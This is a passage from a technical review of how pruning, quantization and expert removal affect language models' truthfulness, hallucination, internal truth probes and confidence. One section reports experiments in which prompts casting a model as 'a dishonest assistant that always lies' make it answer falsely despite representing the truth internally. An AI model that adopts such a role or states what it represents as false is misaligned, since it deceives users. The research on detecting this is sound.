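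Martra thinks MC2 rose because pruning flattened the probabilities, not because the models became more truthful. If they had, MC1 should have risen too, but it hardly moved. Martra acknowledges that the data can't rule out some real improvement. But by 60% pruning, the 3B model's perplexity had risen to more than 17 times its original value, and a model that degraded has very little ability of any kind left.

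The flat MC1 score is less informative about losses because the original 3B model's score had little room to fall. The model scored only 25%, and guessing among five or six options would give 17–20%.

MC2 also didn't rise straight away. With 10% of the neurons removed, the 3B model lost 13 points on MMLU and its MC2 score fell slightly. In the 1B model, MMLU accuracy dropped to the level of guessing at the first pruning step, and most of the gain in MC2 came after that. Forgotten misconceptions might explain part of the early rise, but flattening better explains the later part.

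Martra also pruned the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B. Removing 60% of the neurons lowered its MMLU accuracy from 45.6% to 24.6%, about the level of random guessing, but its TruthfulQA MC2 score barely changed, going from 43.8% to 44.4%. The TruthfulQA result alone would not have revealed the loss of knowledge.

### TruthfulQA scores after quantization

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) built TruthfulnessEval, a set of tests that combines TruthfulQA with simple true-or-false statements. They quantized models to 4 bits with AWQ and GPTQ, and to 2 bits with AQLM, which encodes groups of weights using codebooks of stored patterns. Most of the 2-bit versions were also trained further with PV-tuning, which adapts the quantized weights.

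The table gives TruthfulQA results in percent for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The last row comes from *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, in which Fu, Li and colleagues ran the same tests on pruned models and reported identical scores for the original model.

| Version | MC1 | MC2 | True | Informative | True × informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 38.61 | 58.70 | 60.11 | 27.46 | 16.51 |
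| AWQ, 4 bits | 36.45 | 56.46 | 59.62 | 23.29 | 13.88 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 36.32 | 56.71 | 59.22 | 23.74 | 14.05 |
| AQLM, 2 bits, one 16-bit codebook | 31.89 | 51.70 | 59.74 | 44.17 | 26.39 |
| AQLM, 2 bits, two 8-bit codebooks | 30.63 | 49.53 | 56.21 | 29.11 | 16.36 |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 29.18 | 48.81 | 55.13 | 23.65 | 13.03 |

Quantizing to 4 bits did little harm. With AWQ, MC1 fell by about 17 questions and the share of true answers by about four. Fu, Long and colleagues don't report margins of error, so a single difference of this size could be noise. But they also tested AWQ and GPTQ versions of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B. All four 4-bit versions scored below their originals on every TruthfulQA measure, so there is probably a small real loss.

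They define MC2 as the percentage of questions on which the true answers together receive more probability than the false ones, whereas MC2 is usually the average share of probability given to the true answers. Their MC1 scores correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 790, but most of their MC2 scores don't, so they probably used the usual average and described it wrongly.

Surprisingly, the first 2-bit version had a combined score of 26.39, well above the original's 16.51. Its share of true answers was almost the same as the original's, so the increase came from informativeness, which rose from 27% to 44%. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The full-precision model may have followed this instruction more closely than the 2-bit one, in which case the 2-bit model scored higher because it ignored a request to be cautious.

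The combined score is also a poor measure of how many answers were both true and informative. Fu, Long and colleagues multiplied the two percentages, which is accurate only if truth and informativeness are independent. In TruthfulQA they usually aren't, since the easiest way to be truthful is to say nothing. For the smallest GPT-3, multiplying 37.0% by 72.7% gives 26.9%, but only 14.2% of its answers were both true and informative.

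The share of answers that were both true and informative could be between 0% and 27% for the full-precision Llama and between 4% and 44% for the 2-bit version. These ranges overlap, so the published figures don't establish that the 2-bit model gave more such answers. The researchers had both ratings for each answer, so counting the answers that met both criteria would have settled the question.

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, must have rated at least 12% of the full-precision model's answers as neither true nor informative, since the percentages rated true and rated informative add up to only 88%. This is odd because the benchmark counts "I have no comment" as true. Either these answers were false statements with no bearing on the question, or GPT-4o misjudged some refusals.

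The multiple-choice scores are easier to interpret. The two 2-bit versions and the pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 7–10 points on MC2, whereas Martra's base models gained about that much. Flattening, in which the answer probabilities become more equal, could explain both changes, because Llama-3.1-8B started at 59% and the base models at 38–39%. But it can't fully explain the Llama results, because flattening alone would leave the most probable answer, and therefore MC1, unchanged. MC1 fell from 38.61% to between 29% and 32%, so the compressed versions rank a false answer first on some questions the original model got right.

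### What DoLa recovers

Fu, Long and colleagues tried to recover the lost truthfulness without changing the weights. They used DoLa, a method for picking each token that compares the probabilities from the model's last layer with those from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown in between. The idea is that early layers mostly supply what sounds plausible, while later layers add factual knowledge.

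Suppose the last layer gives a false answer 40% and the true answer 30%, and an earlier layer gave them 40% and 10%. The false answer's probability hasn't changed, but the true answer's has tripled, so DoLa picks the true one. It considers only tokens that already have a fairly high probability in the last layer, because otherwise it might choose a nonsensical token whose probability had risen from almost nothing.

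DoLa raised the MC2 score of the AWQ version of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.46% to 65.87% and that of the full-precision model from 58.70% to 66.48%, so the gap between them shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6. Fu, Long and colleagues conclude that DoLa can offset the damage from quantization. The quantized model with DoLa did score well above the full-precision model without it, but the fair comparison is between two models that both use DoLa.

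Results on other measures were less favourable. The share of true answers rose by 3.9 points in the full-precision model but by only 1.2 in the AWQ version, so the gap widened from 0.5 points to 3.3. On MC1, DoLa lowered the scores of the full-precision model and both 4-bit versions. It raised the scores of the 2-bit versions by 2.4 and 3.8 points, recovering a third to a half of what they had lost.

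DoLa also reduced the differences between versions on MC2. The five versions of Llama ranged from 49.5% to 58.7% without DoLa and from 64.0% to 66.5% with it. Either the 2-bit models had kept almost all of the relevant knowledge, or MC2 becomes less sensitive to damage when DoLa changes the probabilities that MC2 measures. The second explanation is more likely, because on MC1 the 2-bit models with DoLa still scored 4 points below the original model without it.

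### True-or-false statements

Misconceptions are a special kind of error, so TruthfulnessEval also includes plain statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India." The model must reply "True" or "False". The statements cover six topics, including chemical symbols, Spanish words and the home countries of inventors. Some contain "not", and others join two claims with "and" or "or". A separate set, CommonClaim, has 4,450 statements that people labelled true or false from common knowledge. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

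| Version | Plain | With "not" | With "and" | With "or" | CommonClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 55.9 | 77.0 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 54.6 | 76.0 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
| AQLM, 2 bits, one 16-bit codebook | 85.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 48.8 | 75.9 |
| AQLM, 2 bits, two 8-bit codebooks | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 63.5 | 73.2 |

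The 4-bit versions did nearly as well as the full-precision model. We can learn little about quantization from the results on "or" statements, because even the full-precision model scored only slightly better than guessing on them.

The version with two 8-bit codebooks did much worse, and its accuracy on statements with "not" was no better than chance. Fu, Long and colleagues' text contradicts their table by attributing the drop in accuracy to the version with one 16-bit codebook and presenting the other as a remedy. The table is probably right, because a 2-bit Mistral model with two 8-bit codebooks also scored close to 50% on statements with "not", and the Llama version with two 8-bit codebooks did worse on every TruthfulQA measure.

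A chance-level score doesn't mean that the model had lost half of the facts. It still classified 81% of the "and" statements correctly, which it could hardly have done without retaining many of the facts in them. The word "not" may no longer have affected its answers, or the model may have become biased toward one of the two replies. Separate accuracies for true and false statements would help distinguish these explanations.

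Larger models lost less accuracy at 2 bits. Llama-3.1-70B lost less than one point on plain statements and about six on "or" statements, where it had scored 90% at full precision. At 4 bits, the one clear exception to the good results was an AWQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy on "and" statements fell from 92% to 74%. The GPTQ version of the same model scored 93%, so that particular AWQ file probably caused the drop, not 4-bit storage.

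These tests are too easy to reveal a moderate loss of knowledge, because most of the facts are well known and the model only has to recognize a true statement. Even so, the error rate on plain statements rose from 2.8% to 4.9% with AWQ, which is a two-point fall in accuracy but about 70% more mistakes.

### Models that lie when told to

Fu, Long and colleagues repeated the true-or-false tests with instructions about honesty in the prompt. They started with one honest, one neutral and one deceptive instruction and had GPT-4o write five variations of each, making 18 in all. One deceptive prompt describes the model as "a dishonest assistant that always lies."

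Accuracy stayed fairly stable with honest and neutral prompts, but varied widely and often dropped sharply with deceptive ones. The researchers report that deceptive prompts had this effect at full precision, at 4 bits and at 2 bits, so their experiment gives no reason to think that quantization caused it. The paper's summary nevertheless presents the effect as a weakness of quantized models, and its conclusion says that quantization makes models more susceptible to the wording of a prompt.

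It is also doubtful whether obeying an instruction to lie shows dishonesty, because a user who asks for false answers and gets them isn't deceived. It would be more natural to call a model dishonest if it gave an answer that it internally represented as false to a user who wanted the truth. Fu, Long and colleagues didn't test this, but they list several subtler forms of deception as subjects for later work, including lies of omission and deception in pursuit of a goal.

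Lying reliably in a true-or-false test takes as much knowledge as telling the truth. A model that scores 95% with an honest prompt and 5% with a deceptive one identifies the truth equally often with both, but reverses its answers with the deceptive prompt. A model that scores 50% with a deceptive prompt may be unable to distinguish true statements from false ones, or may be following the instruction only half of the time. Distance from 50% would therefore be a more useful measure of compression damage than accuracy. If that distance shrank after compression, the model would have lost either knowledge or the ability to follow the instruction.

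### Truth probes on quantized models

To find out whether a model that gives a false answer still represents the truth internally, Fu, Long and colleagues used truth probes. They recorded the model's activations at the last token before its answer, in each layer, and trained a separate classifier for each layer to label the statements as true or false. The classifier was a logistic regression, which computes:

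probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · a + b)))

Here a is the list of activations, and the classifier learns a list of weights w and a constant b. The product w · a multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If the classifier gets most statements right, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to separate true statements from false ones.

A probe trained and tested on statements about cities could succeed by learning which city names tend to go with which countries, rather than which statements are true. The researchers therefore trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. A probe trained on topics such as cities and animals can't classify Spanish translations unless the model represents truth in a similar way across topics.

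In Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy rose steeply from the early to the middle layers and then levelled off near 100%. The curves were almost the same for the full-precision model and the AWQ version, and for honest and deceptive prompts. Fu, Long and colleagues conclude that the quantized model "knows" the truth even when it gives a false answer. They count a model as knowing if a linear classifier can separate its activations, which is a weaker requirement than the everyday meaning of the word.

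This is good evidence that 4-bit quantization leaves the representation of easy facts intact. It doesn't show that the model uses that representation when it answers. Activation patching is a better test of what affects the answer.

We can also learn little about lost facts from these results. The AWQ version answered 95% of the plain statements correctly without any deceptive prompt, so it still knew nearly all of them. A better test would use the few statements that the original model judged correctly and the quantized model got wrong when asked for the truth. If the probes still classified those correctly, the facts would probably be inaccessible rather than erased. Fu, Long and colleagues report only averages over all statements.

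### Truth probes on pruned models

Fu, Li and colleagues found much more damage to truth probes after pruning. They used Wanda to set half of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B to zero. They then trained new probes on the pruned model's activations at the thirteenth of its 32 layers, where true and false statements had been easiest to separate.

The researchers compared Wanda, which prunes every layer equally, with three methods that prune some layers less than others. OWL, an existing method, prunes less from layers in which many weights have unusually high importance scores. SWL, a baseline they designed, prunes less from layers whose activations separate true statements from false ones well. Their main proposal, TPLO, uses OWL's pruning rates for the first ten layers and SWL's for the rest, then shifts all the rates so that the average is still 50%.

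The table gives average accuracy in percent over 12 sets of statements, half of them with "not". The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as the direction of truth. The third probe, TTPD, also accounts for whether a statement contains a negation.

| Pruning method | Compression sample | Perplexity | Logistic regression | Mass mean | TTPD |
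|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.28 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| Wanda | C4 | 11.97 | 77.8 | 74.9 | 85.6 |
| OWL | C4 | 12.24 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 87.8 |
| SWL | C4 | 12.11 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 84.4 |
| TPLO | C4 | 11.91 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 87.9 |
| TPLO | C4 and enriched TruthfulQA | 12.05 | 80.2 | 78.6 | 88.7 |

Guessing would be right half the time. With Wanda pruning, the TTPD probe lost 18% of its margin over guessing, and logistic regression lost 31%. A fourth probe, which learns without labels, fell from 82% to 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

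A probe's accuracy is only a lower limit on the information in the activations, and part of this decline came from probes missing information that was still there. On statements about cities that contain "not", pruning with Wanda lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 99% to 72%, but lowered the mass-mean probe's accuracy only from 99.7% to 95%. Since both probes read the same activations, the pruned model still separated most of the true statements from the false ones, and logistic regression had failed to find a direction that carried over from the other topics.

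TPLO's best result is 88.7%, in the last row, which Fu, Li and colleagues give as 88% in their summary. It recovers about 40% of the accuracy that the TTPD probe lost under Wanda. OWL also achieves most of that gain. When both methods used the same C4 sample, TPLO scored 87.9% and OWL 87.8%, a difference well within the reported variation between runs.

TPLO's advantage over OWL was larger with the other probes, at 1–3 points, but it didn't hold for every model. In LLaMA-2-13B, the TTPD probe scored 87.2% after TPLO with the C4 sample, slightly below its 87.6% after plain Wanda. The evidence supports pruning some layers less than others, but only weakly supports choosing those layers by how well they separate truth from falsehood. SWL, which relies on that measure alone, did worse than Wanda with all three probes in the table.

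The enriched text in the last row came from TruthfulQA. Fu, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o expand each question and its correct answers into a passage in the style of C4. One passage is about watermelon seeds passing harmlessly through the body. They then combined 64 of these passages with 64 from C4. The combined sample raised TPLO's accuracy with the TTPD probe by 0.8 points but lowered it slightly with the other three probes. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit was inconsistent.

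They also tested the pruned models on TruthfulQA, so the compression sample contained the test's questions and answers. Wanda and TPLO don't train the model, so they can't write the answers into its weights. But they can spare the weights that are most active when the model processes those questions, which could raise its score without making it more truthful on others. With TPLO, adding the enriched text raised Llama's MC1 score only from 29.5% to 30.8% and its share of true answers from 57.0% to 57.9%. With C4 alone, which gives a fairer comparison, TPLO beat Wanda by 0.3 points on MC1 and 1.9 points on true answers. The original model scored 38.6% and 60.1%.

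The overlap is less of a problem for the probe results, because the probes classify separate statements about cities, elements and other topics.

This damage was easy to detect from perplexity, which rose by 45% after pruning with Wanda. In LLaMA-2-13B and a Mistral model, perplexity rose by about a quarter and the TTPD probe lost about six points. Perplexity was less useful for choosing between pruning methods. Llama-3.1-8B had slightly lower perplexity when pruned with SWL than with OWL, but every probe did worse on the SWL version.

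Fu, Li and colleagues want people running pruned models on their own devices to be able to detect when a model outputs a statement that it internally represents as false. Their experiments don't yet test that use, because the probes classified statements the researchers supplied rather than answers the model generated. Lost facts would be particularly hard to detect this way. If pruning has removed what a model stored about who wrote *Middlemarch*, its activations may represent "Charlotte Brontë" as the true answer, and even a probe that works perfectly would then classify that wrong answer as true.

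## Invented content in texts written by pruned models

Trivia questions and truth probes test what a model has stored. In a summarization task, the facts are in the prompt, and the model can go wrong by altering or adding to them. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, even if the source is wrong. Pruned models can often still find an answer in a supplied text after their recall has declined, but writing a paragraph gives them many more chances to invent something.

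Two studies seem to disagree about whether pruning makes models invent more content. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, found that pruned models hallucinated less than the originals. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that heavy pruning made models hallucinate more, and that some got worse at moderate levels of pruning.

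### Removing experts

Yamaguchi and colleagues pruned mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of one large one. A router scores the experts for each token and picks a few of them. The layer then adds up their outputs:

output = Σ g_k × f_k(x)

Here x is the token's activations, f_k(x) is the output of expert k, and g_k is the weight the router gives that expert, which is zero if the router didn't select it. Only a few experts run for each token, but all of them must stay in memory. Expert pruning saves memory by deleting whole experts, whereas Wanda and SparseGPT delete individual weights.

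Suppose the router would pick experts 5 and 9 for a token, but the developer has deleted expert 9. The router then picks the next-ranked expert instead, perhaps expert 12. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, call the resulting difference from the original model's output substitution error. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that substitute experts keep the text fluent while introducing wrong details, but they didn't trace any mistake to a missing expert.

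Experts in large models specialize by subject. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, removed the experts in DeepSeek-R1 that ranked highly only for science questions. Its score on a graduate science exam fell from 70.9% to 59.1%, while its score in a mathematics competition rose slightly. A developer who needs a model only for medicine can therefore run medical text through it and keep the experts that contribute most. Dong and colleagues' method, EASY-EP, scores each expert as follows:

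score = Σ over tokens of g × ‖expert's output‖ × (1 − similarity)

The similarity is between the token's activations before and after the layer adds the experts' outputs, so tokens that the experts change a lot count for more.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared EASY-EP with five other rules, including random deletion. They used four models with 32 to 256 experts per layer and removed between 12.5% and 87.5% of the experts. Each compression sample contained 128 examples from MedINST, a collection of biomedical exercises, and they repeated each experiment with three different samples.

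### Absolute and relative hallucination rates

The models wrote three kinds of text. For RCT, they summarized the abstract of a randomized controlled trial. For Multi-XScience, they wrote the related-work section of a scientific paper, using its abstract and the articles it cites. For Multi-News+, a test outside biomedicine, they wrote texts based on 50 sets of news reports.

Three language models, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the results. For the absolute rate, each judge classified a text as faithful or hallucinated, using a metric from the DeepEval software. Confident AI, which makes DeepEval, defines the metric as the number of source documents that the text contradicts, divided by the total number of source documents. The metric can therefore miss invented details that the sources don't mention.

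For the relative rate, the judges compared a summary from the pruned model with one from the original model and had to choose which contained more unsupported content, with no ties allowed. A rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed three-quarters of the experts from Qwen3.6, the relative rate on the biomedical texts fell to 20%, but the absolute rate on Multi-XScience was 18%, up from 12% when they removed half. The average text shrank from 205 words with the original model to 97. A shorter text makes fewer claims, so it tends to do better in a comparison of total errors, even if a larger share of its claims are wrong.

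### Faithfulness at moderate and extreme pruning

With half their experts removed by a good rule, Qwen3.6 and the older Qwen3 wrote biomedical texts about as faithfully as before. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 did worse on Multi-XScience. GPT-OSS, which has only 32 experts per layer, had an absolute hallucination rate of 10.5% with 37.5% of its experts removed and 17.3% with half removed. Its average score on biomedical writing tasks was still within 3.1% of the original's, so a developer checking only that score would probably have accepted the model. Nemotron 3's hallucination rate rose from 20.1% to 44.7%, but its writing score fell by 7.9%, which gave some warning.

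Faithfulness declined sooner on news, where GPT-OSS's rate of invented content rose from 1.3% to 11.1% with 37.5% of its experts removed. Automatic scores that compare a summary with a reference summary stayed within 2% of their original values for all the models, even with 62.5% of the experts removed. Broader tests could still have revealed the damage, because GPT-OSS lost about a third of its average performance on general tasks with only 12.5% of its experts removed.

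### Mixed samples and 4-bit weights

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried a mixed compression sample, adding 128 general-purpose examples to the biomedical ones. They scored the experts separately on each set and averaged the two scores. The table gives absolute hallucination rates for Qwen3.6 after pruning with EASY-EP. The last column gives the average retention on four general tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and exam knowledge.

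| Experts removed | Sample | RCT | Multi-XScience | Multi-News+ | General retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Biomedical | 1.5% | 12.1% | 3.1% | 68.9% |
| 50% | Mixed | 1.9% | 8.8% | 6.0% | 91.5% |
| 50%, then 4-bit GPTQ | Biomedical | 1.7% | 12.5% | 7.8% | 67.6% |
| 75% | Biomedical | 2.4% | 17.9% | 21.1% | 38.7% |
| 75% | Mixed | 6.1% | 35.8% | 32.3% | 59.7% |

At 50%, the mixed sample was clearly better for general use and only slightly worse for biomedicine. The biomedical sample lowered the model's programming score from 97.0% to 8.3%.

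At 75% pruning, the mixed sample doubled the hallucination rate on Multi-XScience. One likely reason is that only 64 experts per layer remained, so keeping general experts left less room for biomedical ones. But that doesn't explain why the mixed sample also did worse on news, where it should have helped. The results on news and the general tests varied widely between the three runs, so at least one of the mixed versions may have broken down. The Multi-XScience rate varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the doubling doesn't depend on a single bad run.

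This result doesn't justify avoiding varied samples in general. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, pruned GPT-OSS and found that a varied sample resembling the model's training data worked at least as well as text resembling the test. However, they measured task performance, which can remain stable while faithfulness declines.

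Quantizing the half-pruned model to 4 bits barely changed the biomedical rates. On news, the rate rose from 3.1% to 7.8%, but that is about two more contradictory summaries out of 50, and the standard deviations across runs were 3.6 and 5.5 points. The relative rate rose from 37% to 55%. GPTQ also used the biomedical sample, so some extra damage outside biomedicine would be unsurprising, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

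*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 4-bit GPTQ substantially lowered some scores, depending on the model and the task, while 8-bit GPTQ was safe throughout. The steady biomedical rates therefore do not show that 4-bit storage is safe for medical use in general.

### A changed unit that two judges missed

Qwen3, with a quarter of its experts removed, summarized a trial abstract that gave a concentration of 3.8 ng/ml. The summary gave the unit as mg/ml, making the concentration a million times higher. The model's usefulness scores were intact at this level of pruning. Claude marked the summary as unfaithful, but Gemini and GPT accepted it.

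This example shows that a model that looks undamaged can make a serious error, but it doesn't show that pruning caused the error. Unpruned models make such mistakes too, and Yamaguchi and colleagues don't report what the original Qwen3 wrote for this abstract or how often units changed.

The judges' misses matter more for the rest of the study, because the hallucination rates depend on the judges. Three people checked 30 texts, and Yamaguchi and colleagues measured their agreement with the judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For absolute judgments, kappa was 0.64 after extreme pruning and 0.74 after moderate pruning, but only 0.006 after light pruning, which removed at most a quarter of the experts. For relative judgments after moderate pruning it was −0.012, which further weakens the evidence about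 quantization and news. Each figure comes from only 8 to 13 texts. Still, a flat hallucination rate under light pruning could mean either that the models stayed faithful or that the judges overlooked small errors.

### Fewer hallucinations in pruned dense models

Chrysostomou and colleagues used SparseGPT or Wanda to remove half the weights from dense models, which use all their weights for every token. They pruned in both unstructured and 2:4 patterns, with web text from C4 as the compression sample. They excluded two models that pruning had damaged badly, which left Mistral-7B, OPT-IML-30B and three sizes of Llama-2. Each model summarized news articles, legal terms of service and trial abstracts, using three prompts.

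Three automatic scores estimate hallucination risk. Two are versions of SummaC, which check how strongly sentences in the source imply each sentence of the summary. The third, HaRiM+, uses the probabilities of the summary's words with and without the source. Across all models, datasets, pruning settings and scores, the pruned model had a significantly lower risk than the original model in 284 of 300 comparisons.

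Chrysostomou and colleagues divide the original model's score by the pruned model's, and a higher score means a more faithful summary. A ratio of 0.5 therefore means that the pruned model scored twice as high as the original model, not that it invented half as much. If the score rose from 0.3 to 0.6, for example, the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, which is a reduction of less than half.

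People also compared summaries of 100 news articles without knowing which model had written them. The comparison used Llama-2-7B, which had gained most from pruning, and Mistral-7B, which had gained least, both pruned with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern. The table shows how often people chose each model's summary in answer to four questions.

| Which summary... | Llama-2, original | Llama-2, pruned | Mistral, original | Mistral, pruned |
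|---|---|---|---|---|
| has more unsupported content? | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| leaves out more important information? | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| repeats itself more? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| matches the source's meaning better? | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

The difference in unsupported content is unlikely to be due to chance for Llama-2, but it could easily be for Mistral. Both pruned models left out and repeated more, and readers thought the original models' summaries matched the source better overall. A summary that leaves things out has fewer places to make errors, so omissions may explain part of Llama-2's improvement. Shorter texts misled the judges of the heavily pruned Qwen3.6 in a similar way.

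Pruning raised perplexity from 6.49 to 10.79 in Llama-2-7B and from 6.32 to 9.21 in Mistral-7B, so these models are not examples of compression that barely changes perplexity. Unsupported content became less common in their texts despite the higher perplexity.

### Greater reliance on the source

Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge, which makes the model rely more on the document it is summarizing. As evidence, they measured how many words and phrases the summaries shared with their sources. Pruned models whose summaries overlapped more with the sources tended to have a lower hallucination risk, and in Mistral the correlation was as strong as −0.97.

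In the Llama-2 models, overlap with the source fell until sparsity reached about 30%, while the estimated risk was already declining. Copying from the source can explain the larger improvement at 50% sparsity, but not that early decline.

Copying can also raise automatic scores without making a model better at summarizing. A sentence taken word for word from the source is almost certain to pass SummaC. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested several methods meant to make summaries more faithful and found that they didn't consistently beat a control that copied just as much. A similar control for the pruned models would show whether they invent less when they rephrase the source or only copy more of it.

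Separate evidence suggests that a model's stored knowledge can compete with a supplied text. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu et al., 2025) studied questions on which Llama-3-8B's answer from memory contradicted an accurate document. Some feed-forward layers in the middle and later parts of the model were more active for these answers than for answers that agreed with the document. Weakening those layers made the contradictory answers less probable. Pruning could have a similar effect by accident, but unlike this targeted weakening, it also damages the layers that help the model read.

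### How both findings can hold

The conditions tested in the two studies overlap less than their conclusions suggest. Chrysostomou and colleagues stopped at 50% sparsity, and at that level the biomedical texts from Qwen3 and Qwen3.6 showed no clear decline either. The larger increases in hallucination occurred with heavier pruning, on subjects missing from the compression sample, or in GPT-OSS and Nemotron 3.

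The original models also differed in how much they could improve. Llama-2-7B often added unsupported details, so relying more on the source could help it a lot. Qwen3.6 contradicted trial abstracts in only about 1.5% of its summaries even with half its experts removed, so a similar benefit would be hard to detect. Copying also helps less on Multi-XScience, which requires combining several articles, than in summarizing a single news story.

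The measures also differ. SummaC scores how well the source supports the summary, so it should penalize an invented detail that the source doesn't mention, while DeepEval's metric may not. But a sentence copied almost word for word with one wrong unit might still score well on SummaC. Pruning could therefore reduce unsupported additions while increasing small alterations. Researchers could test this by pruning a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with the same compression sample and counting additions and alterations separately, as a share of the claims in each summary.

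## How confident compressed models are in answers they have lost

Losing a fact does less harm if the compressed model declines to answer, or if its probabilities show that the new answer is doubtful. Whether the probabilities show this depends partly on how compression made the answer wrong.

### How a small disturbance produces a confident error

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores z into probabilities:

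p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The following example uses invented numbers and only three possible answers.

| Answer | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.0 | 0.58 | 2.7 | 0.44 |
| Main wrong answer | 2.6 | 0.39 | 2.9 | 0.53 |
| Another wrong answer | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

Compression has moved two logits by 0.3 each, and the model now gives a wrong answer. It assigns that answer a probability of 0.53, almost as high as the 0.58 it used to assign the right one, so someone who saw only the compressed model's output would have no reason to suspect a loss. The right answer now ranks second, much like the lost facts in 4-bit models that dropped only a few ranks.

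The fact was vulnerable because its margin, the gap between the two highest logits, was only 0.4. With a margin of 3, the same disturbance would have left the answer unchanged.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested how far such near-ties explain the changes in a compressed model's output. Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models by quantizing them, pruning them, removing layers or adding random noise. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio counted how often the most probable next token changed, which is called a flip. For small disturbances, the share of tokens that flip is roughly:

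flip rate ≈ ρ × (average size of the change in margin) / 2

Here ρ is the density of near-ties, the share of tokens per unit of margin where the margin is close to zero. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and compression changes each margin by 0.3. About 6% of tokens have a margin below 0.3, so a change of that size could flip them. Only half of the changes narrow the margin, so about 3% of tokens flip. Doubling either ρ or the size of the change would double the flips.

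In each of five text collections, the measured flip rate was 0.93 to 1.09 times the rate the formula predicted. Compression narrowed margins about as often as it widened them. The formula fails when the damage is severe, as with simple rounding to 2 bits, which changed the most probable token 94–100% of the time.

Perplexity can't reveal near-ties because it doesn't measure the gap between the two most likely tokens. Felicio found that total variation tracks flips much more closely. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across all tokens, or about 0.14 in the example above. Averaged over a text, it was nearly equal to the flip rate, with a median of 1.05 flips per unit of total variation. If a compressed model's average total variation is 0.05, a developer can therefore expect about 5% of its next-token choices to differ from the original's.

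Felicio's texts were mostly school mathematics, exam questions and Wikipedia articles, so few of the flipped tokens would have been answers to closed-book questions. A flip can also replace a wrong token with a right one, or one good wording with another. Two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B had almost the same flip rate on school mathematics, but one lost 33 points of accuracy and the other gained 5.

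The same reasoning probably still applies to recalled facts, since the model chooses the tokens of an answer in the same way. It might also explain why the full-precision model's confidence in the right answer added little to Sathyanarayanan and Xu's predictions of which facts would disappear, because that confidence doesn't take the closest rival into account.

Near-ties also limit how confident a model can be in a newly wrong token. Two exactly tied tokens can each have a probability of at most 0.5, so a wrong token that wins narrowly will usually have about 0.5 or less. A longer answer can still look confident, because its length-normalized probability is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and later tokens can raise it. If a model gives "Charlotte" a probability of 0.53 and then "Brontë" 0.99, the whole answer has a length-normalized probability of 0.72.

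### Confidence on lost facts

Wu and colleagues used this length-normalized probability to measure how confident compressed models were in the wrong answers that had replaced right ones. Such probabilities are often too high or too low, so the researchers corrected them with isotonic regression, which uses questions with known answers to estimate how often the model is right at each level of raw confidence. If answers with a raw confidence of about 0.7 are right half of the time, the method changes 0.7 to 0.5. An answer with a higher raw confidence never gets a lower corrected value.

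They fitted the correction separately for each version of each model on a fifth of the questions, and reported results on the rest. The table shows the share of correct answers that three mildly compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B lost, and their median corrected confidence in the wrong answers that replaced them. The three medians in each set are for the least popular, middle and most popular thirds of subjects.

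| Compression | PopQA, lost | PopQA, median confidence | Head-to-Tail, lost | Head-to-Tail, median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 22.3% | 0.50, 0.56, 0.60 | 26.3% | 0.63, 0.65, 0.67 |
| Wanda, 30% sparsity | 22.6% | 0.51, 0.53, 0.59 | 26.5% | 0.57, 0.61, 0.64 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 35.0% | 0.46, 0.49, 0.51 | 46.7% | 0.51, 0.55, 0.59 |

A developer who checked perplexity could have detected these losses, because it rose by 19%, 30% and 39% in the three versions. The losses also varied a lot between methods and models. At each method's mildest setting, the three models lost between 7.5% and 56.5% of their correct PopQA answers.

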